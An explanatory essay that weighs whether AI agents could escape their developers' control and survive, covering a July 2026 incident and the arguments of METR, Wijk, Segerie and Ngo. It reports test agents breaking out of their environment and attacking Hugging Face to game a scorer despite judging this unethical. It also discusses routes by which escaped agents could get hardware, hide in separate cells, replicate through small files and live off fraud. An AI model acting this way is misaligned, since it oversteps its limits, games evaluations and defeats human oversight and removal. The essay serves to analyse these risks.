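# Which early observations would settle disputes about whether AI systems can escape and survive

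## What the dispute over AI escape is about

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who have read the same accounts disagree about whether this was an escape.

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, and a goal that it pursues over many steps. The dispute over AI escape is about whether such agents could keep running elsewhere, outside their developer's control, get the computers and money they need, and survive attempts to remove them. Nobody has reported an AI system doing all of this. The dispute is about systems of the next few years, and each side treats today's incidents as a hint of what those systems could do.

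The first reactions to the July case differed widely. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the case a "warning shot" against making models smarter. In the same report, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that cyberattacks are as old as the internet and that the same skills also serve defenders. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considered it the clearest warning shot so far. The security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed the people who had designed the test, relaxed some of the normal controls and underestimated the model. These reactions partly reflect a real disagreement about danger, but much of the dispute is about what the word "escape" means.

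### Four events that share a name

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that headlines conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and infiltration from inside. The most useful distinction between them is whether the developer can still switch the AI off.

| Event | What happens | Can the developer switch it off? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
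| Breaking in | An agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system | Yes, if the agent runs on the developer's computers | Had happened |
| Breaking out (breakout) | An agent reaches systems or networks outside the environment its developer meant it to stay in, while still running on the developer's computers | Yes | Had happened |
| Full escape | An AI runs on hardware that its developer does not control | No | Hypothetical |
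| Infiltration from inside (rogue internal deployment) | Agents run inside an AI company's own systems without its knowledge or permission | Yes, once the company finds them | Hypothetical |

Sourbut calls full escape and infiltration "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Breaking in is the most familiar of the four, since human criminals do it every day and cause great but mostly manageable harm.

The July agents broke out of their environment and then broke into Hugging Face, but they did not fully escape, because they ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time. The way the attack faded reflects this dependence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the case on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the attack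 faded once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators they had identified, though the agents had also found little of use to them. The case was not an infiltration in the sense above either, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and only their conduct was unauthorised. The July case was therefore an escape in the sense of a breakout, but not a full escape.

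Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, instead sorts the incidents by cause: a flaw that the agent found, a network setting that people got wrong, trusted software outside the test environment acting on something the agent wrote, and a controlled study. This scheme is more useful to an engineer who has to repair something, but less relevant to whether an AI could keep running after its developer wanted to stop it. One of Miner's cases does help to clear up a common confusion between an AI escaping and its code running elsewhere. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude published a harmful software package, which then ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. The package was a program Claude had written, and Claude itself did not move to those systems.

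Whether an AI agent has escaped depends on whether it still needs its developer's computers to run its model. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and for a leading model they fill a very large file. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model, but without the file, an agent has to send each request to a computer that has it. An agent could therefore set up its tools and notes on a rented server on another continent and still not have escaped, if every step of its thinking ran on the developer's machines. The developer could stop it by refusing its requests. To avoid this, the agent would need a copy of its own weights or the use of another model.

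Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on hardware the developer does not control. These open-weight models have all escaped if the definition is taken literally. Hardly anyone finds that alarming in itself, since a person started each copy and can stop it. The interesting question with open-weight models is whether an escaped AI could survive, meaning that it would have the hardware and money to keep running despite attempts to remove it.

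### A chain of claims

"AI could escape and survive" sounds like one claim, but it is at least six, and each depends on those before it.

1. The system gets out of the environment its developer set for it.
2. It obtains a copy of its own weights, or access to another model good enough to do the work.
3. It finds hardware that can run that model.
4. It pays for the hardware or steals it, and keeps doing so.
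5. It avoids removal by the developer, hosting companies, police and anyone else who wants it gone.
6. It stays capable enough to matter while companies with far more hardware bring out newer models.

Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. It covers the claims about copying and hardware, while survival covers those about payment and removal. *RepliBench*, a suite of 86 tasks for measuring such abilities, divides the middle of the chain similarly, into obtaining resources, taking the weights, replicating onto new hardware and persisting there. It does not cover the last claim, that an escaped AI would matter. A task suite can hardly measure that, because it depends on what everyone else has by then.

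The probability of the whole chain is the product of six conditional probabilities:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the six claims a 90% chance if the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a chance of about 53%. Lowering any one claim to 10% reduces that to about 6%, even with the other five still at 90%. This is why a person can take the July case seriously and hardly change their overall view. If they had given breakout a 50% chance, and everything after it a 4% chance, the case would raise breakout to 100% but the whole chain only from 2% to 4%.

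Confidence in one claim also doesn't justify much confidence in the next, because the obstacles differ in kind. To get out of a test environment, an AI system mostly has to get past software, which stays the same until somebody notices. To avoid removal, it has to evade people who know they have a problem and change their methods. To pay for hardware, it has to deal regularly with businesses that can ask questions. O'Reilly, an expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, separates copying from avoiding detection. He says that even if current models succeeded in copying themselves, they would almost certainly be caught, because moving files of that size across a network makes so much "noise". *RepliBench* similarly found that the five leading models it tested succeeded on many of the components of self-replication, but concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replicating,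 though they were improving rapidly.

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make the overall chance of success look too low. General competence helps with several of these steps, so an agent that has got through the early ones is probably better than average at the later ones, and the 4% in the example should have risen somewhat after July. An agent may also be able to avoid some steps. If it can use an open-weight model, it doesn't need to take its own weights, and if it steals computing time, it doesn't need to pay for it. Finally, one success may be enough. If a single attempt has one chance in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would not stay independent for long, because defenders tend to close a route after they have seen it used. How fast they would close it is part of the dispute.

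### Why the argument is about early AI

The dispute is about early AI, which here means an AI system near the level of a skilled human professional and well short of superintelligence, which would far outclass people at nearly everything. There is much less to argue about with superintelligence, because a system assumed to be better than its pursuers at everything would survive almost by definition. Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that self-sustaining AI agents were a neglected danger. A critic who answered the post thought the danger overrated for models "in the broad human or slightly-superhuman ballpark", but conceded, as most parties do, that superintelligences "could do all of this".

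It is harder to draw conclusions about early AI. Skilled people rent servers under false names, live off fraud and hide from the police for years, but many get caught. An AI system of about their ability might have advantages over them, such as running as many copies at once, and disadvantages, such as needing specialised hardware to run. Whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages is an open empirical question.

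Timing is another reason, because early AI comes before superintelligence and so would meet roughly the defences that exist now. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* focuses on about the same range of ability, beyond the models available when it was written but below superintelligence, though its concern is harm from AI systems that people have deliberately deployed.

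"The level of a skilled professional" is a loose measure, because a system can be an expert at one trade and a beginner at another. Loughborough University's expert saw no rogue AI in the July case, but did see models that linked several vulnerabilities across different systems and sustained a complex sequence of actions, which is professional-level work in hacking alone. Whether early AI has arrived will have different answers for hacking, earning a steady income and staying hidden, and the weakest skill matters most when a chain of steps requires all three.

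### Ability and inclination

Whether an AI could escape and survive is a separate question from whether it would try. The same Loughborough expert made this distinction, saying that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and that poor containment is no evidence that an AI chose to escape.

The expert seems to be right that the agents were not seeking freedom. Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to get a passing mark, and attacked Hugging Face chiefly for clues about how an automated scorer would mark their task, which many of them had correctly judged to be impossible. But the expert also said that the model had in many ways done exactly what it had been told to do. That claim is harder to defend after the investigation, which found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this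 sort of conduct to training that rewards models for convincing people, by whatever means they can find, that they have solved a problem. If that account is correct, a hard enough task can be sufficient to make an agent leave its environment, even if it is not seeking freedom.

This section is mainly about whether AI systems can escape and survive, not whether they would try, for two reasons. First, a person can supply the motive by deliberately releasing a self-spreading agent, and Segerie pointed out that the idea of building one is "very accessible". Second, a system that cannot keep itself running outside its developer's control will not survive there, whatever its motives.

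Ability and willingness are hard to separate in practice, because an ability only shows when a system tries to use it. A model that holds back in a test looks the same as one that cannot do the task. The July agents had no evident need for copies of themselves, so the fact that they did not fully escape is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

### From yardstick to danger

Much of this dispute's vocabulary comes from attempts to measure ability. In December 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* used the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for an agent's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. Agents at the time completed only the easiest of its 12 tasks. ARA was an appealing measure because evaluators can break it into concrete tasks and watch whether an agent completes them. It also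 marked a threshold beyond which other measurements would become less trustworthy, since it may be much harder to put limits on what a system can do once it can gather resources and adapt by itself.

ARA had been used as a measure of other dangers, but Segerie's May 2024 post treated it as a threat model, meaning an account of how harm would come about, and called for an international treaty against its spread. A critic who replied to the post objected specifically to this shift. The critic said ARA had been introduced "primarily as a benchmark rather than a threat model", as something that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that people had since lost sight of the difference.

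That history is a little too simple. The 2023 paper already warned that systems capable of ARA "could have wide-reaching and hard-to-anticipate consequences", so concern about ARA itself was there from the start. The critic's distinction still matters for interpreting any test result. If a model passes the tasks, people who use ARA to measure competence will conclude that the model is capable enough to deserve caution generally, perhaps most of all in the work its own developer gives it, while people who fear ARA itself will conclude that it is closer to happening.

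### Cruxes

A person's crux is a belief that, if changed, would change their view of the larger question. Two people can both doubt that escaped AI would amount to much and have different cruxes. O'Reilly, as Futurism reports it, doubts it because the files are too big to move unnoticed. The critic of Segerie's post relies more on competition, arguing that an escaped AI would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with a small fraction of their hardware, while hiding from everyone.

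If a model copied itself between machines in a realistic trial, and experienced defenders who were watching for it failed to notice, O'Reilly would have reason to reconsider. The critic could accept the result in full and still reply that the copy would be obsolete within a year. To change their mind, the critic would need to see something like an agent on modest hardware keeping pace with the leading models, which a trial of covert copying cannot show. An early observation helps settle the dispute only to the extent that it bears on a claim someone's position depends on, and only if the two sides had expected different results.

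## The case that escaped AIs would persist

People who expect escaped AIs to persist argue that defenders would have to find every copy, because the AI could survive with just one that they missed. They mostly don't argue that such AIs would be powerful. They assume that a capable model has already got loose, whether because it escaped, somebody stole it or its developer published it. They defend the later claims in the chain, about hardware, payment and removal.

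In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR concluded that no decisive barrier would stop AI agents that can replicate and adapt autonomously from growing to a population of thousands or millions of human-equivalents. A human-equivalent is enough running AI to do one person's work. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) draws on this threat model in describing such systems.

"No decisive barrier" means only that no single obstacle looks sure to stop the agents. They may still be likely to fail somewhere. Someone could accept the conclusion and give the agents a 60% chance of getting past each of the obstacles of hardware, payment and removal, which leaves about a 22% chance of getting past all three. But the conclusion does rule out the common and comforting view that one of these obstacles is enough to stop them.

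### Why removal might fail

In a 2024 forum discussion, Wijk, who later co-wrote the METR and Redwood investigation of the July case, argued that AIs of roughly human level might be difficult to shut down fully in a world like today's, even with a concerted global effort. He assumed that the AIs had money, but they would still have to get GPUs (the chips that run AI models), set them up, and evade whoever was looking for them.

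He thought it would be nearly impossible to keep the agents from getting any GPUs. Large numbers of gaming cards and data-centre chips around the world are untracked, and many sellers and rental firms ask for very little proof of identity. Agents might also get people to buy GPUs for them. Even if the US and its allies confiscated gaming cards en masse, the agents would still get by as long as a few other countries kept laxer rules, perhaps to attract AI talent frustrated by the strict ones.

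Setting up the hardware worried him less. He thought agents could probably find businesses in many parts of the world willing to house their machines without asking much. If controls were very strict, agents could fall back on small installations of their own, each drawing too little power to be easy to find.

Escaped AIs might need some skill in security to evade the police. Wijk imagined the agents working as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to plan its own security, so that the methods that exposed one would not expose the others. He noted that even well-funded opponents have found it very difficult to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks fully.

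The arithmetic favours the cells as long as they really are separate. If defenders find each cell with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n cells survives is

P(at least one survives) = 1 − pⁿ

If defenders have a 95% chance of finding each of 100 cells, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cell survives is about 99.4%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that finds one cell may find them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cells share a weakness that exposes all of them and that defenders discover it. The chance that any cell survives is then at most 50%, however many there are. The argument therefore depends less on the number of cells than on whether copies of a single model can come up with really different ways of hiding, which is an empirical question.

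Wijk thought none of this required superhuman ability, though many parts were challenging. He concluded that if tests clearly showed a model couldn't manage the necessary security operation, this would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat as an independent rogue agent. Such a result would not rule out sabotage from inside the company that built the model.

He was also explicit about what he was not claiming:

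- that rogue AIs could get 5% or more of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate company
- that these skills alone would let them take over, or even do significant damage
- that "somewhat dumb" agents copying themselves into a massive disaster should be a main focus of concern

He thought that limiting the scale of rogue AIs was "certainly possible", and that their position would worsen over time as the world handled newer and better GPUs more carefully. He therefore agreed with much of what critics say about competition.

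Wijk's claim is therefore narrower than METR's. His is about whether the number of running copies ever reaches zero, while METR's is also about how high that number could go. The two claims are compatible, but evidence for one may not support the other. If a dozen agents survived for years in obscure parts of the internet, that would prove Wijk right, but METR's larger figures would remain as speculative as before.

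### Whether society would react in time

Segerie's 2024 post is more pessimistic, largely because of how he expected people to behave. He distinguished agents that can copy themselves but adapt poorly from agents with full adaptation, which could hide successfully and resist shutdown. He thought society could probably stop the first kind if they became disruptive enough, but he was very unsure how strongly it would respond and whether it would do better than it had with Covid. He put a 60% probability on full adaptation starting an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

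He expected a late response because he thought early agents that could copy themselves but not yet fully adapt would do more good than harm overall, so people would go on developing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures lag behind.

By the time people wanted to act, they would have only poor options. The original model would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete it. Switching off the internet would eventually starve cities, because the world's logistics depend on it. Restarting every machine at the large cloud providers wouldn't be enough either, since agents could lie dormant on local computers and individuals could download the model and launch it again. An AI that people keep relaunching has not survived by its own efforts, but it would still be hard to remove.

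The process is also easier to start when a person releases the agent deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats release by a person and an agent replicating on its own initiative as separate threats, and acknowledges that the second faces additional barriers. But all the models that completed its experiments were publicly available, and the paper argues that once an agent has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate, there is "no single off switch".

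Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous escaped system could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a report from the policy institute RAND on extreme countermeasures, such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground, or an attempt to shut down the global internet. He argues that even these might not be enough, because some data centres have shielding. He accepts that other self-replicating systems might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. No government would destroy electronics across a continent to remove agents that were running scams. The limit on removing early AI is therefore probably how much effort and disruption people will accept, and a nuisance could persist because nobody thinks it is worth removing.

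In May 2024 Segerie guessed that the time left "might be 6 months or 5 years". The six months passed without anyone reporting such an agent, and the five years end in 2029. He said his main uncertainty was whether convincing warning shots would come before the point of no return. The July case seems to have been a convincing warning for at least some of the people who matter most. By 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted slower progress, according to Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. This is some evidence against Segerie's fear that nobody would react, but much weaker evidence that anyone could remove an AI that had already spread.

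### Agents that leave the weights behind

The arguments so far are about AIs that run their own copy of a model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, points out that many agents could spread without one. Its main example is OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a long-running agent. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, hold the instructions and character that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and the agent usually uses a model hosted by an AI company. To replicate, the agent copies its text files to another server and starts the program there.

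The essay conservatively puts the weights of a large model at about a terabyte, and estimates that an agent's files, including its history and to-do lists, would rarely exceed a millionth of that. O'Reilly's objection that copying would make too much "noise" on a network therefore doesn't apply to these agents.

Such an agent has not fully escaped, because the company that hosts the model can refuse the agent's requests. But the company would first have to recognise those requests among everyone else's, and the agent could move to another company's model. The essay reviews the ways to shut the agent down, none of which is reliable alone.

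| Who could act | What they could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Shut down the agent's server | Works well with ordinary hosts, less well if the agent is hidden or runs on a distributed system |
| AI companies | Refuse the agent's requests to the model | The agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model |
| Financial services | Cut off its money | Fairly easy with credit cards, harder with cryptocurrency |
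| Security researchers | Use flaws in the agent's software against it | The software's developers are patching such flaws quickly |

According to the essay, shutdown would range from simple to very difficult. It would be hardest for an agent that has decentralised hosting and an open-weight model. Such an agent has fully escaped, so the two threats eventually merge.

The essay compares these agents to computer viruses, which lose people a lot of money and trust but don't endanger civilisation. In the comments, the author put the chance of serious harm from the agents in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. Open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models could do a lot to stop the agents. Each improvement in open-weight models weakens this defence, the only one the author seems to trust. One commenter gave even odds that such replicators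 would appear at all by the end of 2026.

The essay's more worrying argument is that escaped agents could evolve. Agents that are better at hiding or earning leave more copies, and changing one line in a text file is enough to produce a variant. The same commenter compared a half-finished removal campaign to a half-finished course of antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with more room. The author agreed, provided that evolution had really got going, but remarked elsewhere that plenty of lineages go extinct. A lot depends on whether the average variant works about as well as its parent, which nobody seems to have measured.

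The author credits *RepliBench* with first describing this kind of replication, in April 2025. A follow-up from April 2026, *Persona self-replication experiment*, criticises AI safety researchers for usually assuming that "the AI" means the weights. If that criticism is right, agents using a company's model could spread even if the company guarded its weights perfectly.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Counting from mid-September 2026, that period runs from March to September 2027.

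He based this on two observations. He wrote that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The July agents had also attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group. They did little damage, but he believed an equally misaligned but much more capable swarm could be catastrophic.

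Amodei's warning is about what a swarm could do if it behaved as badly as the July agents, and he published it with a plan to prevent this. If September 2027 arrived without such an attack, that would not refute him, since swarms might have the ability and not use it. The warning also isn't quite about escape, since a swarm could build a botnet without leaving its developer's computers. If the hijacked machines kept running harmful software after the developer switched off the agents, the botnet would be very damaging, but the AI would not have survived.

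Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described the missing step to Ortutay (2026) in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. He said an agent could run on outside hardware, either by paying for it or by using it without the owner's knowledge. "They can't unplug you," he said of an AI in that position. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money. Together, his account and Amodei's come close to METR's threat model, but their timetable is much shorter than Segerie's upper estimate.

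### What this position predicts

If escaped AIs would persist, some of them should keep running for months after people start trying to remove them. Survival before then is much weaker evidence, because a program can sit for a year on a server that everyone has forgotten. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes testing whether an agent can keep itself running for, say, a week. Passing would show that the agent can maintain itself, but Wijk's claim is about a concerted effort to shut it down, so a proper test must include people trying to do that.

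If escaped AIs can persist, the same agents should also return after removal campaigns that seemed to succeed. Emotet, a family of malicious software, returned in this way. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. This is evidence that a large international operation can fall short of complete removal. It isn't evidence that software could recover without people, because Emotet had criminals behind it who could rebuild what the police had taken. On the evolutionary version of the argument, each campaign should also be harder than the last, because earlier ones will have removed the agents that were easiest to find.

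METR's larger figures also require growth. Let R be the average number of working copies an agent makes before defenders remove it. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. After ten generations, 1,000 agents would become about 2,600 with an R of 1.1, and about 350 with an R of 0.9. Growth to millions would require R to stay above 1 for a long time, even as defenders learned and the cheapest hardware ran out. For Wijk to be right, R only has to stay around 1 somewhere.

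These predictions are all about agents that somebody has noticed, but the position also implies that some would go unnoticed. A lack of sightings is therefore weak evidence against a few well-hidden agents. It is much stronger evidence against millions of agents, which would need so much hardware and money that sellers, banks or the victims of their scams would probably notice.

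## The case that escaped AIs would stay marginal

People who expect escaped AIs to stay marginal mostly accept that some early AIs could escape. They doubt that such an AI could do much afterwards, because it would have little hardware, have to evade pursuit, and face competition from better models that people run openly.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this case in 2024 in reply to *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He is the critic of Segerie's post whose objections came up earlier. His argument has three steps:

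1. An escaped AI would live at the edges of society and would constantly have to fend off people trying to find it and shut it down.
2. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power.
3. If it grew enough to spend serious money, it would also have to fool the police and withstand general scrutiny.

These demands get in each other's way. An escaped AI needs more hardware to keep up, but Ngo pointed out that the more labour such agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per month of doing something that an investigator notices. The chance that somebody notices at least one of n copies in a given month is

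P(at least one noticed) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 10 copies that is about 10%, and for 500 copies about 99%. Having many separate cells makes it hard to remove them all, as Wijk argues, but it also makes it hard to keep them all secret.

Growth could also make the agents better at hiding. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting escaped agents from public information, notes that an AI's capability, unlike a human adversary's, grows with its computing power. According to the paper, early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent might pace its activity and find a cover that looks legitimate. Ngo's argument holds only if visibility grows faster than skill at hiding, which is plausible for early AI but hard to show without a real case.

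He also thought money was a weak point because, although crime is hard to stop, paying for computing power is relatively easy to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the investigation of the July case, wasn't convinced, because governments would have to control the purchase and rental of fairly ordinary AI servers. Another participant mentioned renting three such servers the week before without any identity check. That shows how loose the rules were in 2024, but they might be tightened if escaped agents became a known problem.

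### Whether anyone would be chasing

Ngo's first step assumes that people would try hard to remove escaped AIs. One participant in the discussion gave only about a 60% chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs. The participant knew of no law in any country against an autonomous AI existing, as long as it obeyed other laws. Removing them all would require help from dozens of governments, or cyberattacks on computers in countries that refused. If the agents behaved like small companies and didn't interfere with others, many people would question whether they were doing any harm.

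Segerie made a similar point, and Ngo replied that it depends on scale. Ngo argued that agents using millions of dollars' worth of computing power would in effect be large criminal organisations, and that there are many ways to catch those.

This seems right. But if pursuit grows with size and harm, large and destructive groups of agents get removed, while small and inoffensive ones may last for years because nobody bothers to pursue them. So Ngo's argument supports the claim that escaped AIs would stay small more strongly than the claim that they would disappear.

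### Falling behind

The second step, about whether an escaped AI could keep up with newer models, is the most distinctive part of the case. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an escaped AI that never improved would face models that can complete tasks 8 times as long as it can after one year, and 64 times as long after two.

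But an escaped AI may not have to do its own research. One participant asked why a good hacker couldn't steal the companies' progress. Segerie expected the open-source community to do much of that research, by finding ways to shrink models and spread them over many machines. An agent that can switch models could also download each new open-weight model as it comes out. It would then stay about as far behind the leaders as open-weight models do, instead of falling further behind every month. Ngo's demand that it match the companies' rate of improvement is therefore too strict, though he is probably right that it would never catch up this way.

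In July 2026 a commenter in another forum discussion argued on economic grounds that escaped AIs would stay marginal. Running Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on one's own hardware is expensive, and so difficult that people become mildly famous online for doing it. Most people can make do with a smaller model, but an escaped AI has less room to do so because it has to compete for hosting with everyone else who wants the hardware, including criminals with access to the best models. The commenter thought competition also explained why so few people earn a "passive income" from AI. Anyone with GPT-3 in 2011 could have become rich, but a business built on GPT-3 today would quickly lose to rivals with current models.

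Somebody replied that models will become much cheaper to run, and that AIs might also design effective self-spreading malware. The commenter answered that what matters is how capable a small model without backing is compared with the huge models that governments and companies pay for, not the absolute cost.

Cheaper models would not necessarily help an escaped agent, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an ordinary company needs $1 of computing to do a job, and competition has pushed the price down to just above $1. An escaped agent that pays twice as much for its computing loses nearly $1 on every job. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the company's cost falls to 10 cents and the price soon follows, while the agent pays 20 cents and still loses money. A participant in the 2024 discussion had similarly argued that companies would run self-copying agents of their own, under human management,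 until the price of AI services and the cost of computing were equal, which would leave no profit for an escaped agent to live on.

The example stops working if the agent doesn't pay for its computing or doesn't sell anything. An agent that steals half its computing breaks even at the old price. One that lives off fraud takes what its victims have, which doesn't shrink when computing gets cheaper. Such an agent would still have to compete with human fraudsters who use better models, and with banks that use them to detect fraud. But criminals don't need to be the most capable people in the economy to make a living. The argument from relative capability is therefore strong when applied to agents that earn money honestly, but much weaker when applied to agents that steal.

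For now there is little survival or growth by escaped AIs to observe. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines AI systems that could pay for their own operation, says today's agents typically depend on computing power provided by a human operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* accepts that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, but adds that each generation brings self-replication closer to cheap hardware. Cheap hardware would greatly help an agent survive, because an agent that fits on one neglected machine has hardly any costs to cover, but it would help less with growth, since rivals get the same savings.

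### What happens in a slowdown

Greenblatt agreed with Ngo that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) wasn't a very compelling threat on its own. He worried about it mostly because people might decide to slow AI development down, and escaped AIs might then overtake the companies that had stopped. The argument that escaped AIs would fall behind depends on the leading companies continuing to advance.

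Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate on such a slowdown could also limit escaped agents. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the US and China raced to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. He argued that the smaller problem would keep shrinking relative to the main one, and that the political will to solve the main one would be enough to solve both.

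Greenblatt thought this reduced the risk without removing it. Companies have human employees, which makes them easier to track and shut down, while escaped agents could have vast amounts of skilled labour and no staff. He suspected that a full defence might require things organisations would be unwilling to do, such as releasing large numbers of controlled AI agents that might break the law themselves. He gave two rough numbers:

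- He thought Ngo's claim about throttling was likely to be true, at maybe 60%.
- Quite powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. If it would otherwise have had a 50% chance, it would now have 40%.

A slowdown seemed less likely in 2024 than it does now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for one. It also needs fewer parties to cooperate than throttling does. A few companies train the leading models, so an agreement among them and their governments would achieve much of a slowdown. Throttling escaped agents would require help from many hosting companies and private owners of hardware, including those in countries that never joined the agreement. Ngo's inference from slowdowns to throttling is reasonable if the main obstacle is political will, but less so if it is the number of people who have to cooperate.

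### A proxy for danger

Ngo complained that people had mistaken a benchmark for a threat model. He reported that Paul Christiano, who had worked on the early plans for using such tests, also regretted how far people were treating ARA as a threat in its own right. Ngo thought that a model that fails at ARA is mostly safe only because the bar is so low. He said most humans could do tasks like those involved in buying computing power, whereas the more plausible threats involve hacking at an expert level or beyond.

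Greenblatt wanted to keep a larger role for ARA, arguing that it makes a reasonable threshold because ruling it out is a fairly natural way to rule out most direct danger. Once a model is capable of ARA, he argued, even moderate skill at improving itself would make the situation look scary, and evaluators would struggle to rule that skill out because there are so many routes to it. He also guessed that ARA requires the skill of a decent but not amazing software engineer, which most humans lack. Ngo conceded that Greenblatt was probably right about this.

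If that guess was right, a lack of engineering skill no longer holds agents back. *Signals in the Noise* reports that by early 2026 leading models could complete well-scoped software tasks that take human experts more than four hours. Nobody has reported a surviving escaped AI since, which suggests that ARA requires more than engineering skill, or that few capable agents have tried.

Some of the people who developed the measure did worry about ARA itself. In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a researcher at ARC Evals (later METR) tried to define a threshold at which models might pose significant risks from ARA. In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's co-founder said METR was looking for the first way models could do really destructive things, which isn't necessarily where most of the risk lies. An AI that can gather resources and coordinate its copies should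 become dangerous at a lower level of skill than one that can't.

By then METR was mostly studying a different question, whether models could substantially speed up AI research. Barnes explained that once they could, any other danger might arrive very quickly, and that a thief who stole such a model might quickly bring them about too. This is close to Ngo's view of where the important things happen, but it isn't evidence that escaped AIs would fail. An evaluator with limited staff picks the tests that reveal the most, so METR could think other tests matter more and still conclude, as it later did, that no decisive barrier would stop such agents.

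### Failing to survive and failing to matter

"Escaped AIs would stay marginal" can mean that they wouldn't survive, or that they would hardly matter even if they did. Ngo's point about constant pursuit supports the first claim, and his point about computing power supports the second. An agent that kept running for two years despite serious attempts to remove it would refute only the first claim. If every known escaped agent disappeared within a week, but one shut down a hospital network first, that would refute only the second.

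Most of the people in the 2024 discussion disagreed less than they seemed to. Wijk argued that escaped AIs could survive, but he explicitly did not claim that they could compete with companies or do significant damage. Ngo's view is compatible with this. When Segerie pressed him, he said that something "pretty annoying" that killed some people would still be very small compared with the benefits of AI.

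People also disagree about what it would take for escaped AIs to matter. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario with forecasts attached, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Many of them still take instructions from the people who released them. In November they are still well behind the leading companies' own models and lack the computing power to make meaningful advances themselves. By Ngo's standard, they have failed at that point. Yet many already break the law for money, and some attack infrastructure, mostly without success. In early 2027 someone obtains a leading model's weights and sells them, and that model soon replaces most of the rogue population. The author expected the model's size to limit the population to a few million instances at most. The damage helps set off protests of more than 50,000 people, and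 governments respond with strict identity checks on anyone renting computing power.

The scenario has the first wave of rogue AIs emerging in mid-2026, which looks too early so far, since nobody has reported one. But it illustrates how an AI well behind the leaders could still affect people's lives, and how a leak could let it catch up without doing any research. Barnes had a related worry. She suspected that some things are safe only because nobody can cheaply recruit many skilled people to a destructive cause, and that agents of ordinary professional ability would be enough to change that.

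### What this position predicts

If escaped AIs wouldn't survive, most should disappear within weeks or months of someone starting to look for them. If defenders remove half of a group every month and the agents make no new copies, about one of 1,000 agents would be left after ten months. A few long-lived agents would still fit the view that escaped AIs wouldn't matter, provided they were small and harmless enough for people to ignore.

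If this case is right, escaped agents should earn little, and more of it should come from crime and stolen computing than from honest work. The argument from relative capability also implies that an agent's income should fall each time companies release a better model that the agent can't obtain. Steady earnings through several such releases would seriously weaken the argument, even if the sums were small.

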